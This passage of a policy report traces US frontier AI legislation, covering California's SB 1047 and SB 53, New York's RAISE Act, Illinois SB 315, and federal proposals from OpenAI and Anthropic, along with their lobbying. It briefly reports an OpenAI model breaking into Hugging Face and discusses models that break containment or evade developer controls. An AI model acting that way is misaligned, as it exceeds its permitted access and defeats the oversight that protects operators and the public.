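| Before any harm, enforce only publication of a safety plan, honesty about it, carrying it out, and imminent dangers | Partly done; the Attorney General could still seek court orders over the whole bill | Largely done |
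| Make the quality of the plan count when a court decides liability for a catastrophe | Done | Absent |
| Allow 15 days for incident reports instead of 72 hours | Not done | 15 days |
| Protect whistleblowing by direct employees only, and on fewer subjects | Not done | Covers only employees whose job is to handle severe risks |
| Drop customer checks by cloud providers | Not done | Absent |

On 21 August, six days after the amendments, Anthropic and OpenAI both sent letters about the bill. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new text was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version, and that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain. The company did not ask Newsom to sign, and it still worried that state rules for auditors could bring back the rigid enforcement it had objected to.

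OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it opposed the bill. It argued that weapons risks were a national security matter, that federal agencies had the expertise, and that state regulators would compete with them for scarce staff. It also said that companies might leave California, and that states could still legislate on subjects such as biased hiring software and deepfakes. Anthropic conceded in its letter that the federal government might in theory be the better regulator, but predicted, correctly so far, that Congress would not act in time.

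Google and Meta had also written to Wiener with concerns, and Meta said the bill could make California unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in many AI start-ups, vocally opposed the bill. The trade associations also remained opposed after the August changes. On 23 August, the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition told Assembly members that no amount of clarification could fix the bill (*Floor Alert*, 2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Newsom to veto the bill.

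SB 1047 first passed the Senate by 32 votes to 1. Later concessions won Anthropic's guarded approval, but the bill lost votes. The amended version passed by 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office.

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA joined the supporters in September with a letter that The Verge first reported. The Verge Today linked the letter to performers' experience of sexual deepfakes and their fear that digital replicas would replace them, problems the bill's risk assessments did not directly address. The legislature had already finished the text, so the union could influence only the governor's decision.

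Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. The veto message from the Office of the Governor of California (2024) opens with the industry's importance to the state, which is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Newsom faulted the bill for ignoring how models were used. He also warned that a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous as a large one, and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He rejected the idea, close to OpenAI's position, that California had no role in regulating AI's national security risks.

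### California SB 53

Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on frontier AI, and Wiener returned with a narrower bill, SB 53. It had no shutdown requirement, no checks on cloud customers, no ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model and no new liability for catastrophes. It set duties on publication, incident reporting and whistleblowers, and revived CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster that the Chamber of Progress had praised in 2024 while opposing the rest of SB 1047.

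The bill met little resistance in the Senate. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) recorded committee votes of 13–0, 13–0 and 6–0, and the full Senate passed the bill 37–0. Most of the bargaining came later, in the Assembly. The July version examined by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) would have required large developers to undergo yearly outside audits from 2030, but that clause was gone by September. The committee's September analysis attributes the changes since its July vote to "opposition concerns". Encode, one of the groups sponsoring the bill, told CalMatters (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*) that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments.

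SEIU supported SB 53, and business groups including the Chamber of Commerce opposed it. OpenAI did not endorse it and, in a separate letter to Newsom, again asked for consistent federal guidelines. Anthropic endorsed the bill a few days after the September amendments and called it a "trust but verify" approach, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. Anthropic still preferred federal rules but would not wait for them.

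Anthropic had given its main reason the year before, when it said that some competitors had no safety plan and that nothing stopped those with one from misrepresenting it. SB 53 addressed both problems. It placed little new burden on Anthropic, which already published a plan, and competitors could no longer gain by dropping theirs. However, the law is weaker on liability than Anthropic's 2024 proposal. It leaves out the company's request that developers, including Anthropic itself, be liable when a poor plan contributes to a catastrophe.

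Newsom's signing of SB 53 also weakens his explanation for the earlier veto. He had rejected the previous bill partly because it ignored small, specialised models, but SB 53 does no more about them, since its thresholds are based on compute and revenue. The two bills differed more in what they required. Before Newsom signed SB 53, MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) described the decision as a possible repeat of the previous year's fight.

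### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, in June 2025. The bill would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047 capped penalties at 10 per cent of a model's development cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, which gives the same amounts for a model that cost $100 million.

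The RAISE Act did not reach Governor Kathy Hochul until December. New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it early in the next session, through what the state calls a chapter amendment. Hochul used this process to propose replacing the bill's text with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). City & State New York (2025) reported that she treated this as her best offer and that talks seemed to have stalled before the two sides settled.

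The legislators won a few changes to the California text. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred, rather than within 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers, enforces the law and can write regulations. Repeat violations can cost $3 million. The fines are higher than California's but lower than those in the original bill, so the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* called them an increase, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* called them lower.

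The ban on releasing unreasonably risky models disappeared, but it is less clear when the audit requirement did. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reported that the legislature passed an audit requirement, which was then dropped after months of negotiation "featuring heavy industry influence". According to MultiState, however, audits and whistleblower protections were in earlier drafts and the initial proposal. If both were gone before the June vote, Hochul's rewrite did not remove them, although industry influence might still have led to their removal.

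Hochul wrote in her approval message that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (2025). She also presented the law as a standard shared with California while Washington failed to act, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. The sponsors blamed lobbyists and venture capitalists, who had spent millions against the bill. Hochul signed the act in December and the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). New York's legislature doesn't publish lists of supporters and opponents as California's committees do, so it is harder to tell where unions stood.

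### Illinois SB 315

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The House had passed it unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The law resembles California's and New York's but requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) described the audit requirement as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws.

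The audits begin in January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later, and the law sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 315's whistleblowing rules also go further than California's. Large developers must keep an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to employees who use it and send quarterly summaries to their directors. Employees can also call the state attorney general's workplace rights hotline.

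Capitol News Illinois reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill in the General Assembly. TechNet's representative, Ninia Linero, objected to the audits, telling a committee in May that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The NYU Stern Center said Anthropic and OpenAI were absent from the fierce technology lobby against the bill.

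The Illinois audits are less demanding than those California legislators proposed in June 2024. The California proposal would have required an auditor's certificate before a developer could release a model. Illinois requires only an audit of whether the company complied with a framework it wrote itself. This partly addresses TechNet's complaint, because it is easier to judge whether a company followed its own framework than whether a model is safe. Compliance could still be hard to judge if the framework is vague.

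OpenAI and Anthropic accepted mandatory audits in this form by supporting a bill that contains an audit clause. Their support does not show that they wanted the audits, or that they would accept an auditor with the power to call a framework inadequate.

### What survived

The comparisons below are between each law and its nearest earlier version, so SB 53 is compared with SB 1047 as it passed, and SB 315 with SB 53.

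| Bill | Kept | Weakened | Removed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, from March to August 2024 | Safety plan, shutdown capability, cloud customer checks, 72-hour incident reports | Civil penalties, which came to require harm or an imminent threat | Frontier Model Division, perjury provision, exemption for models certified as safe | Compulsory audits; whistleblower protection for contractors |
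| SB 53, against SB 1047 | Published safety plan, incident reports, CalCompute | Reporting deadline, from 72 hours to 15 days; whistleblower protection | Audits, shutdown capability, cloud customer checks, ban on unreasonably risky releases, catastrophe liability | $500 million revenue threshold for the heavier duties |
| RAISE Act, from June 2025 to the agreed text | Safety plan, 72-hour incident reports | Fines, from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million | Ban on unreasonably risky releases; by NYU Stern's account, audits | Oversight office funded by developers |
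| SB 315, against SB 53 | Published framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Nothing major | Nothing major | Yearly audits, anonymous reporting channel |

The state laws all kept the requirements to publish a safety plan and report incidents. Large developers had already promised to publish plans, and business groups fought harder against provisions that let others judge the plan or block a release. The audit requirement was the exception, as it was dropped and later returned in a milder form.

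### From letters to text

Anthropic's July 2024 letter is the clearest case of lobbying that changed a bill. The letter listed the changes Anthropic wanted, and Wiener amended the bill 23 days later. He said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. Anthropic had asked for a fine-tuning threshold of $10 million or 10 per cent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater, and the amended bill used $10 million. The matching figure suggests Anthropic's influence because, although many critics wanted a narrower bill, fewer would have chosen that figure independently.

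Anthropic's letter probably does not fully explain even the limit on penalties. In June, a month before Anthropic wrote, Wiener had promised the privacy committee to rework the bill's enforcement provisions, so the limit may have been coming anyway, and the letter may have mainly affected how far it went. Wiener also had a reason to credit Anthropic, because OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill and he would have wanted to show that he had listened to one leading laboratory.

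Wiener had also agreed in June to expand whistleblower protection, which helps explain why Anthropic's request to narrow it failed. By late July, Anthropic was objecting to language covering contractors and subcontractors and to new powers for the state's Labor Commissioner, neither of which was in the committee's June summary. This is the one part of SB 1047 that unions might be expected to have influenced. SEIU was on record supporting the bill, and Anthropic complained that the wording could cover workers as remote from AI development as food vendors. But no document links the union to the clause, and the evidence shows only that SEIU's support came first.

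The Chamber of Commerce's letters had a documented effect, though not always the one it wanted. The privacy committee quoted the Chamber's criticism of the shutdown requirement and then narrowed that requirement to exclude modified copies outside a developer's control. The committee also quoted the Chamber's criticism of the safety exemption, but responded by giving more developers more duties. Advocacy groups also had some success. In April the Future of Life Institute asked for independent audits, and Senate staff quoted the request with approval. The Assembly committee made audits compulsory in June. The request probably contributed to that change, but a different committee made it, so the connection is not proved.

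Newsom's reasons for vetoing the bill were closer to the business coalition's position than to OpenAI's. The coalition had complained in a June letter that the bill regulated the technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications", and Newsom gave this as one of his main reasons. The similarity is weak evidence of influence, however, because Newsom could have reached the same conclusion without reading the letter. His veto message also includes nothing about the private meetings and calls that usually surround such a decision.

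The official analysis of SB 53 confirms that opponents obtained concessions, but it doesn't connect each concession to a particular opponent. The 15-day reporting period matches the one Anthropic had requested by letter 14 months earlier. The letter may have influenced the drafters, or they may have chosen a round number after listening to several companies and the governor's experts.

Industry influenced New York's law indirectly, through California's SB 53. There is good evidence that Hochul's proposal determined the structure of the final law, but weaker evidence about why she made it. Industry pressure is a plausible reason, and so is her stated wish for one standard across two large states. These explanations overlap, since SB 53 was itself, according to City & State, the product of significant changes requested by AI developers. By copying the Californian text, Hochul adopted concessions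 that companies had won in Sacramento, whether or not anyone had lobbied her for them. Lobbying on an early state law may therefore matter more than the law's own reach suggests, because other states can copy it.

In Illinois, TechNet asked for a change and did not get it. The Illinois law may show that audits pass when leading developers stop opposing them, but it is only one case, and its audit was milder than California's 2024 version. The near-unanimous votes also suggest that the bill might have passed without the two companies.

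### How positions have moved since 2024

OpenAI's position has changed the most. In 2024 it told Wiener that frontier regulation belonged to the federal government, and in 2026 it supported a state frontier law with a duty that neither California nor New York imposes. It may still prefer federal regulation, since a company already subject to two similar laws loses little from a third and can keep asking for a single federal standard.

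Anthropic refused to support SB 1047 as drafted, then gave it guarded approval, and later endorsed SB 53 and supported SB 315. Its position on audits changed less than it appears to have. Anthropic's August 2024 letter listed third-party auditors among the ways to keep regulation adaptable, and its concern was that the state would dictate how auditors worked.

TechNet opposed SB 1047 outright, but its recorded objection in Illinois was to one clause. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both California bills. NYU Stern's description of the Illinois lobby makes exceptions only for OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that other large developers, perhaps including Google and Meta, had not moved as far as those two. SEIU supported both California bills, even though the second gave workers narrower whistleblower protection than the first.

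## What AI developers and their staff ask of Congress

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked Congress for binding rules on frontier developers and published terms they would accept. Their first proposals differed mainly over whether the government should be able to stop a model. The leaders of Google DeepMind, Microsoft's AI division and xAI have backed oversight in much vaguer terms. The public requests grew stronger during 2026, especially after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face that summer. But the draft bill that Anthropic's lobbyists took to Congress in October was weaker than the company's published proposals.

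### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI announced its proposal on 3 June 2026 in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). It called for a national framework based on the California, New York and Illinois laws, wider government preparation for AI-related threats, and a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department.

*OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the terms OpenAI proposes. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits, report incidents, secure model weights and protect whistleblowers, and they would get no blanket immunity from lawsuits. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models, but its role would be to recommend mitigations, "not to approve or block deployments". In exchange, Congress would preempt state laws on the same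 frontier risks.

On these terms OpenAI would take on little that the three states don't already require, apart from the CAISI evaluation, and it would be protected from stricter state laws later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised OpenAI for specifying preemption far more fully than the tests, thresholds and assessors on which the rest of the plan depends. If Congress passed such a law, states could lose their powers while federal agencies were still working out their measurement methods.

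Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had been lobbying states as a fallback because the industry's push for a federal law was foundering. Lehane calls this "reverse federalism", in which similar state laws would add up to a national baseline that Congress could later adopt.

By September OpenAI wanted Congress to act before it adjourned. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, and said OpenAI expected to support bills that "materially" raised the safety bar. He said the rules should apply only to the handful of well-funded laboratories building the most capable systems, and should not become a way to restrict open models, whose weights anyone can download.

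Lehane also endorsed four California bills, two of them on independent AI assessors and auditors, and admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to back some of the four. All four had already passed the legislature, so the endorsements could influence only Governor Newsom. Lehane listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported", but the company did not endorse it while Newsom was deciding whether to sign, and seems to have supported it only once it was law.

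The evidence that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act is weaker. According to the newsletter amuseonx, the Washington Examiner reported on 15 September that OpenAI's lobbyists were supporting regulatory provisions in the bill. That falls short of endorsing the whole bill, and the bill's emergency orders, which would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model, conflict with the position OpenAI took in June. The company may have changed its position since then. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued on 30 November for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, with laboratories proving their safeguards before they cross each threshold. Such limits require someone with the power to refuse permission, which OpenAI withheld from CAISI in its June blueprint.

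### Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework eight days after OpenAI's proposal. The framework would cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the compute threshold in the FRONTIER Act, if they also have more than $500 million in annual revenue from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

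Neither scope is broader in every case. A laboratory that spends $1.2 billion a year would face the full set of duties Anthropic proposes, but if it had no revenue it would stay in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier. A laboratory with $100 million in annual revenue and $500 million in annual spending would fall outside Anthropic's scope, but over three years it would meet both tests for the FRONTIER Act's middle tier.

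Covered developers would test for the risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish a safety framework and a risk report every six months. They would also report serious incidents within 15 days, the deadline Anthropic asked California to adopt in 2024.

Within six months of enactment, each developer would also need an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, get access to the most capable models, and publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's conclusions about risk. This review would go further than the Illinois audit, which checks only whether a company followed its own plan. The developer could not stop the evaluator from publishing criticism, except to protect confidential information.

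Anthropic wrote that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter dangerous models, but it offered options rather than one design. In the option it described most fully, an agency could act in four situations:

- the developer had not completed or published the required reports;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's or evaluator's own assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

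The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models, or in extreme cases limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to go through a court and bar it from relying on its own view of the risk. With that last safeguard, a lenient evaluator could leave the agency with nothing to act on as long as the paperwork was in order.

Anthropic also says Congress should preempt state law only if the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in the framework, and only for the specific functions the federal law takes over. It adds that following the federal rules should not give a company immunity under state law.

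### The bill that leaked in October

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been pitching a draft bill to lawmakers. According to Reuters' account of the report, carried by CNA as *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. This list omits automated research, the fourth risk in the June framework.

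Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia to halt a model, and no other federal agency or officer could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. Evaluators would register with Commerce and could take payment from the developers they assessed, provided the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell Commerce. The bill would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

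Mowshowitz collected reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. The mildest was from Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency powers and on letting agencies write further rules. He also thought it odd that evaluators would not need a government licence, since unlicensed auditors would compete to offer laboratories the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that states would lose the power to suspend a model to protect their residents, while the federal power would become very hard to use. The Commerce Department would have to show in detail that nothing else could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer.

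Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, argued that by Anthropic's own standard the draft should not have preempted state law at all. He said it was weaker than the June framework and, in places, weaker than existing state law, for example on internal use and reporting deadlines.

The motive for weakening the emergency powers was reasonable, because a president who disliked a company could abuse them, as Bullock conceded. Anthropic had more cause than most to worry about that, since the Pentagon banned it in February and in June the administration forced it to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks. The risk of abuse is a reason to have a judge review an order quickly, but it doesn't explain why the judge should count the developer's losses or why states should lose their powers.

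Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied in a statement that thezvi reprinted. He said the draft translated the June framework into legislative language, had gone to a few congressional offices and was open to change. On preemption, he said the draft already left child protection, whistleblower law and common-law liability to the states. He said Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states could also set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model.

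Cimino compared the court's role in blocking a model to emergency orders against dangerous workplaces. Mowshowitz answered that a court can issue a temporary order of that kind without first notifying the employer, so if the same system were copied faithfully, the court would stop the model and hear the arguments afterwards. Cimino agreed that the bar for blocking could not be so high that nobody ever used the power.

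He defended the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion on the grounds that it was California's, though he thought it was probably time to revisit it. The Hugging Face break-in would have fallen far short of it. Cimino pointed out that developers would still have to report a model that broke containment and reached outside systems, and that a court could halt a model's internal use as well as its release. He did not directly answer Bores's objection that the draft failed Anthropic's own test for preemption.

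### Amodei's outline for legislation

The draft had also fallen behind what Anthropic's chief executive was saying in public. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of development, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

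Altman and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said within hours that they agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the direction. At the White House on 29 September, the laboratories signed an accord that relied on voluntary steps such as internal and external safety audits. The signatories included Altman, Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

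On 30 November, with Democrats due to take control of Congress in January, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gave five elements for a law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, set them out:

- a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or deploys one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents;
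- mandatory testing by the government or by organisations it licenses, with a government power to block releases, training and internal use;
- evaluators inside every frontier company, with "roughly employee-like access";
- a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems improve AI systems without human involvement;
- a way to moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

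The speed limit would be a waiting period. After a company trained a significantly stronger model, it could not use that model to develop the next one for perhaps 60 to 90 days, which would give people time to study it. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The gap between 14 days and 60 suggests why Amodei wants a law, since a company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, and he wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

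The outline would reverse much of the October draft. It would let the government act on an "unacceptable risk to the public" rather than an imminent catastrophe, through a defined administrative process. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) also quotes Amodei promising to lobby for as much of the outline as possible, "with states largely free to adopt stronger protections". His one condition was that the rules come with strong export controls on chips, so that American restraint does not help China catch up. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he publicly backed three export bills that lawmakers were trying to add to the annual defence legislation.

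| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Finding needed | Outside evaluation | What states would keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI blueprint, June | Nobody; CAISI recommends changes | None | CAISI tests and independent audits | Laws outside frontier safety |
| Anthropic framework, June | An agency, possibly only through a court | A listed violation, including a finding of significant catastrophic risk | At least one independent evaluator, who publishes a review | Everything outside the federal functions; all powers if the federal law is weak |
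| FRONTIER Act, July | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Yearly audits; licensed assessors for the largest developers | Most rules on the use of AI |
| Leaked Anthropic draft, October | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | Child protection, whistleblower law, common-law liability |
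| Amodei outline, November | The government, through a defined process | Unacceptable risk to the public | Government or licensed testers, plus embedded evaluators | Freedom to go further, in most respects |

Bullock liked the essay but doubted that it would guide the company's lobbying. He noted that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, the October draft, which included none of the essay's proposals. He suggested that somebody write the bill Amodei described and see whether Anthropic endorsed it. Nobody has tried this, so the outline is weak evidence of what Amodei's lobbyists will accept, though it is good evidence of what he will say in public.

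Others thought the outline itself was too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, said that waits of this length would still let progress accelerate dramatically. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project argued that nobody knows how to judge a model's future dangers reliably, so approving models one by one could give dangerous work official endorsement.

### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

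The other large developers have said less about the contents of a federal law. According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), each of the three leading developers had published a blueprint for federal legislation by the summer. The third is presumably Google's. ARI complained that no proposal at the time would require a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. Hassabis has since endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, a principle that leaves open who would enforce it.

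Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in an interview that "there is no path forward without regulation", VandeHei and Allen reported. Musk's position on federal law consists of agreeing with Amodei in September and signing the accord. Neither man tied his support to a particular bill or a stated concession, so Congress has little to hold either of them to.

Meta's spending is better evidence of its position than its signature on the accord. It put $65 million into its AI campaign in the midterm elections and then withdrew $25 million, according to a journalist's report quoted by Mowshowitz, who classed the money as anti-regulation. Meta also has a particular reason to fear a law that can pull a model from use, because it has released the weights of many of its models and cannot recall the copies other people hold.

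### The capture charge

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, answered Amodei's September essay the next day in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). Sacks wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so they could slow down without anyone's permission. He added that they had commercial reasons to do so, since a damaging cyberattack would expose them to lawsuits and customers dislike unpredictable models. If they still wanted an antitrust exemption, a federal approval process and evaluators to police their competitors, he considered that a bid for regulatory capture. Vice President JD Vance also said he was uneasy that the frontier companies were the ones asking for rules.

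Amodei answers that even if most companies behave safely, a single defector can put the public at risk. The dispute depends on how far behind the other companies are. Sacks described them as not even at the frontier, but *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), another Townhall article alleging regulatory capture, put the best open models only about four months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, a pause by two companies would gain a few months at most, and Amodei has the stronger argument on this point. Anthropic also did roughly what Sacks had asked when it delayed its next model on its own, yet Sacks still described the November outline as regulatory capture.

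The argument that audits favour large companies is harder to answer, because an audit costs a small company about as much as a large one, whereas liability grows with the harm a product does. A company that wanted protection from competitors would therefore ask for audits and avoid talking about liability, and Townhall noted that Amodei's September essay did not mention product liability. When Amodei published his November outline, Sacks said that the costs would not work for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses build for themselves.

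The published proposals mostly exempt small models. A business that earns $20 million from a customised model would have no obligations under Anthropic's framework, and OpenAI wants rules for only a handful of laboratories. The FRONTIER Act is slightly more likely to cover such a business, because its lowest tier has no minimum revenue and the original training run counts when a firm adapts another company's large model. Even then, the firm would only have to file reports.

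Fixed costs would weigh most on a company that had just crossed a threshold, but a company with $500 million in annual revenue can survive that disadvantage.

A shortage of auditors could hurt developers more than the fees. Anthropic conceded in June that a mature set of independent evaluators did not yet exist. amuseonx compared the danger to a bridge inspection law under which only three firms qualify as inspectors and every appointment takes nine months, so the wait amounts to a ban. The 12-engineer laboratory it gave as an example of a victim would not face that wait. The FRONTIER Act requires licensed assessors only for its top tier, so a shortage would delay the incumbents first. The middle tier needs only a yearly compliance audit, although it might struggle to find an auditor if the same few firms did both jobs. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's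 audit agency, review the assessor market every year for capacity and barriers to entry.

The auditors' possible lack of independence is a more serious weakness. Sacks said that METR, an evaluation group Amodei had named as a suitable outside evaluator, was "intertwined" with Anthropic's investors and staff, and Townhall traced safety groups' funding to two Anthropic investors. Such ties could make an evaluator more lenient with one laboratory than with another, though they would not prove bias. The June framework's remedies included disclosure of funding, a common industry fund to pay evaluators, and random assignment of evaluators to developers. The October draft instead let developers pay their evaluators directly, and Cimino said that Anthropic was still thinking about how to stop companies from shopping for lenient evaluators.

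The companies' positions on earlier bills do not fit a plan to burden rivals. California's SB 1047, as the legislature passed it, would have bound every large developer and required a yearly outside audit, which should have suited an incumbent seeking protection. OpenAI opposed it, Google and Meta raised concerns, and Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement. OpenAI and Anthropic later supported the Illinois audits, but this does not show whether they wanted to burden rivals, because both could easily afford the audits.

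The record better fits the other kind of capture, in which an industry obtains rules too weak to constrain it. The October draft would have replaced state laws with a federal power that was hard to use, which would have saved Anthropic more than an audit fee would cost its competitors. Amodei's November outline carries the opposite risk, that a regulator would keep out new competitors. Townhall's example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business and approved no new trunk carriers in 40 years. Neither company's June proposal gave a regulator that kind of control, but a government that can block training comes closer to it. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring the agency to treat models of equal capability alike, as Anthropic suggested in June.

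Observers also disagree about whether companies should write bills at all. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, told Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, that AI companies should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author". Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security replied that officials lack the expertise to regulate without them. Both points apply to the October draft. It contained useful detail on evaluators' access to information, which Bullock thought better than the FRONTIER Act's, but its limits on enforcement suited the company that wrote it.

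### Where staff differ from their employers

On 28 July 2026, more than six weeks before Amodei's first essay, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which more than 1,100 of them signed. The signatories asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their employers took up the issue later, and Amodei's essay went further than the letter by saying that companies must slow down now. The signatories were self-selected, so the letter does not show what most employees think.

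Some staff want more than any of the companies has offered. According to Axios reporting that VandeHei and Allen summarised, many OpenAI and Anthropic staff think it is no longer safe to release the strongest models the two companies have in-house, and some want to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed parts of that reporting but still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Google DeepMind has not endorsed Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence, though one of its engineers has. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving systems.

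These employees have patchy legal protection. SB 53 covers only staff whose job is to handle catastrophic risks, so an engineer on a training team who thinks the next model is too dangerous to build would probably not qualify. Illinois also gives employees a way to report concerns anonymously. Congress has passed no whistleblower law specific to AI, and the FRONTIER Act would not create one.

The companies have asked for more than that bill contains. OpenAI's blueprint includes whistleblower protection, and Anthropic's framework would cover contractors and forbid contracts that stop people from reporting to the authorities. Anthropic's October draft also included whistleblower protections, and Cimino said it would leave state whistleblower laws in place. Developers give up little by supporting these rules, because state laws already require some of them.

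Whistleblower laws mainly cover reports to an agency or a superior, so they would give little protection to somebody who signs an open letter or endorses a bill. California's Labor Code bars private employers from controlling their employees' political activities, including by threatening dismissal, which would probably protect an engineer in San Francisco who publicly supported the Sanders and Casar ban. It would not allow that engineer to reveal confidential information in support of the argument. Coxon spoke out as he resigned, when his employer could no longer dismiss him, but former employees can still be sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

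## Trade associations, investors and business users

Most businesses with an interest in AI law have never trained a frontier model. The trade associations that lobby for many of them have resisted binding state rules more consistently than Anthropic or OpenAI has. Investors who want lighter rules have relied more on campaign money, and Anthropic has helped fund a rival effort.

### Whom the associations represent

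The U.S. Chamber of Commerce represents businesses of every kind, most of which use AI without building it. The technology associations have narrower memberships. TechNet's members range from start-ups to the largest technology companies, while the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) mainly represents large suppliers of hardware, software and cloud services. NetChoice represents online businesses, and the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) represents electronics and technology companies. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) told Connecticut legislators that its member firms employ more than 1.6 million people.

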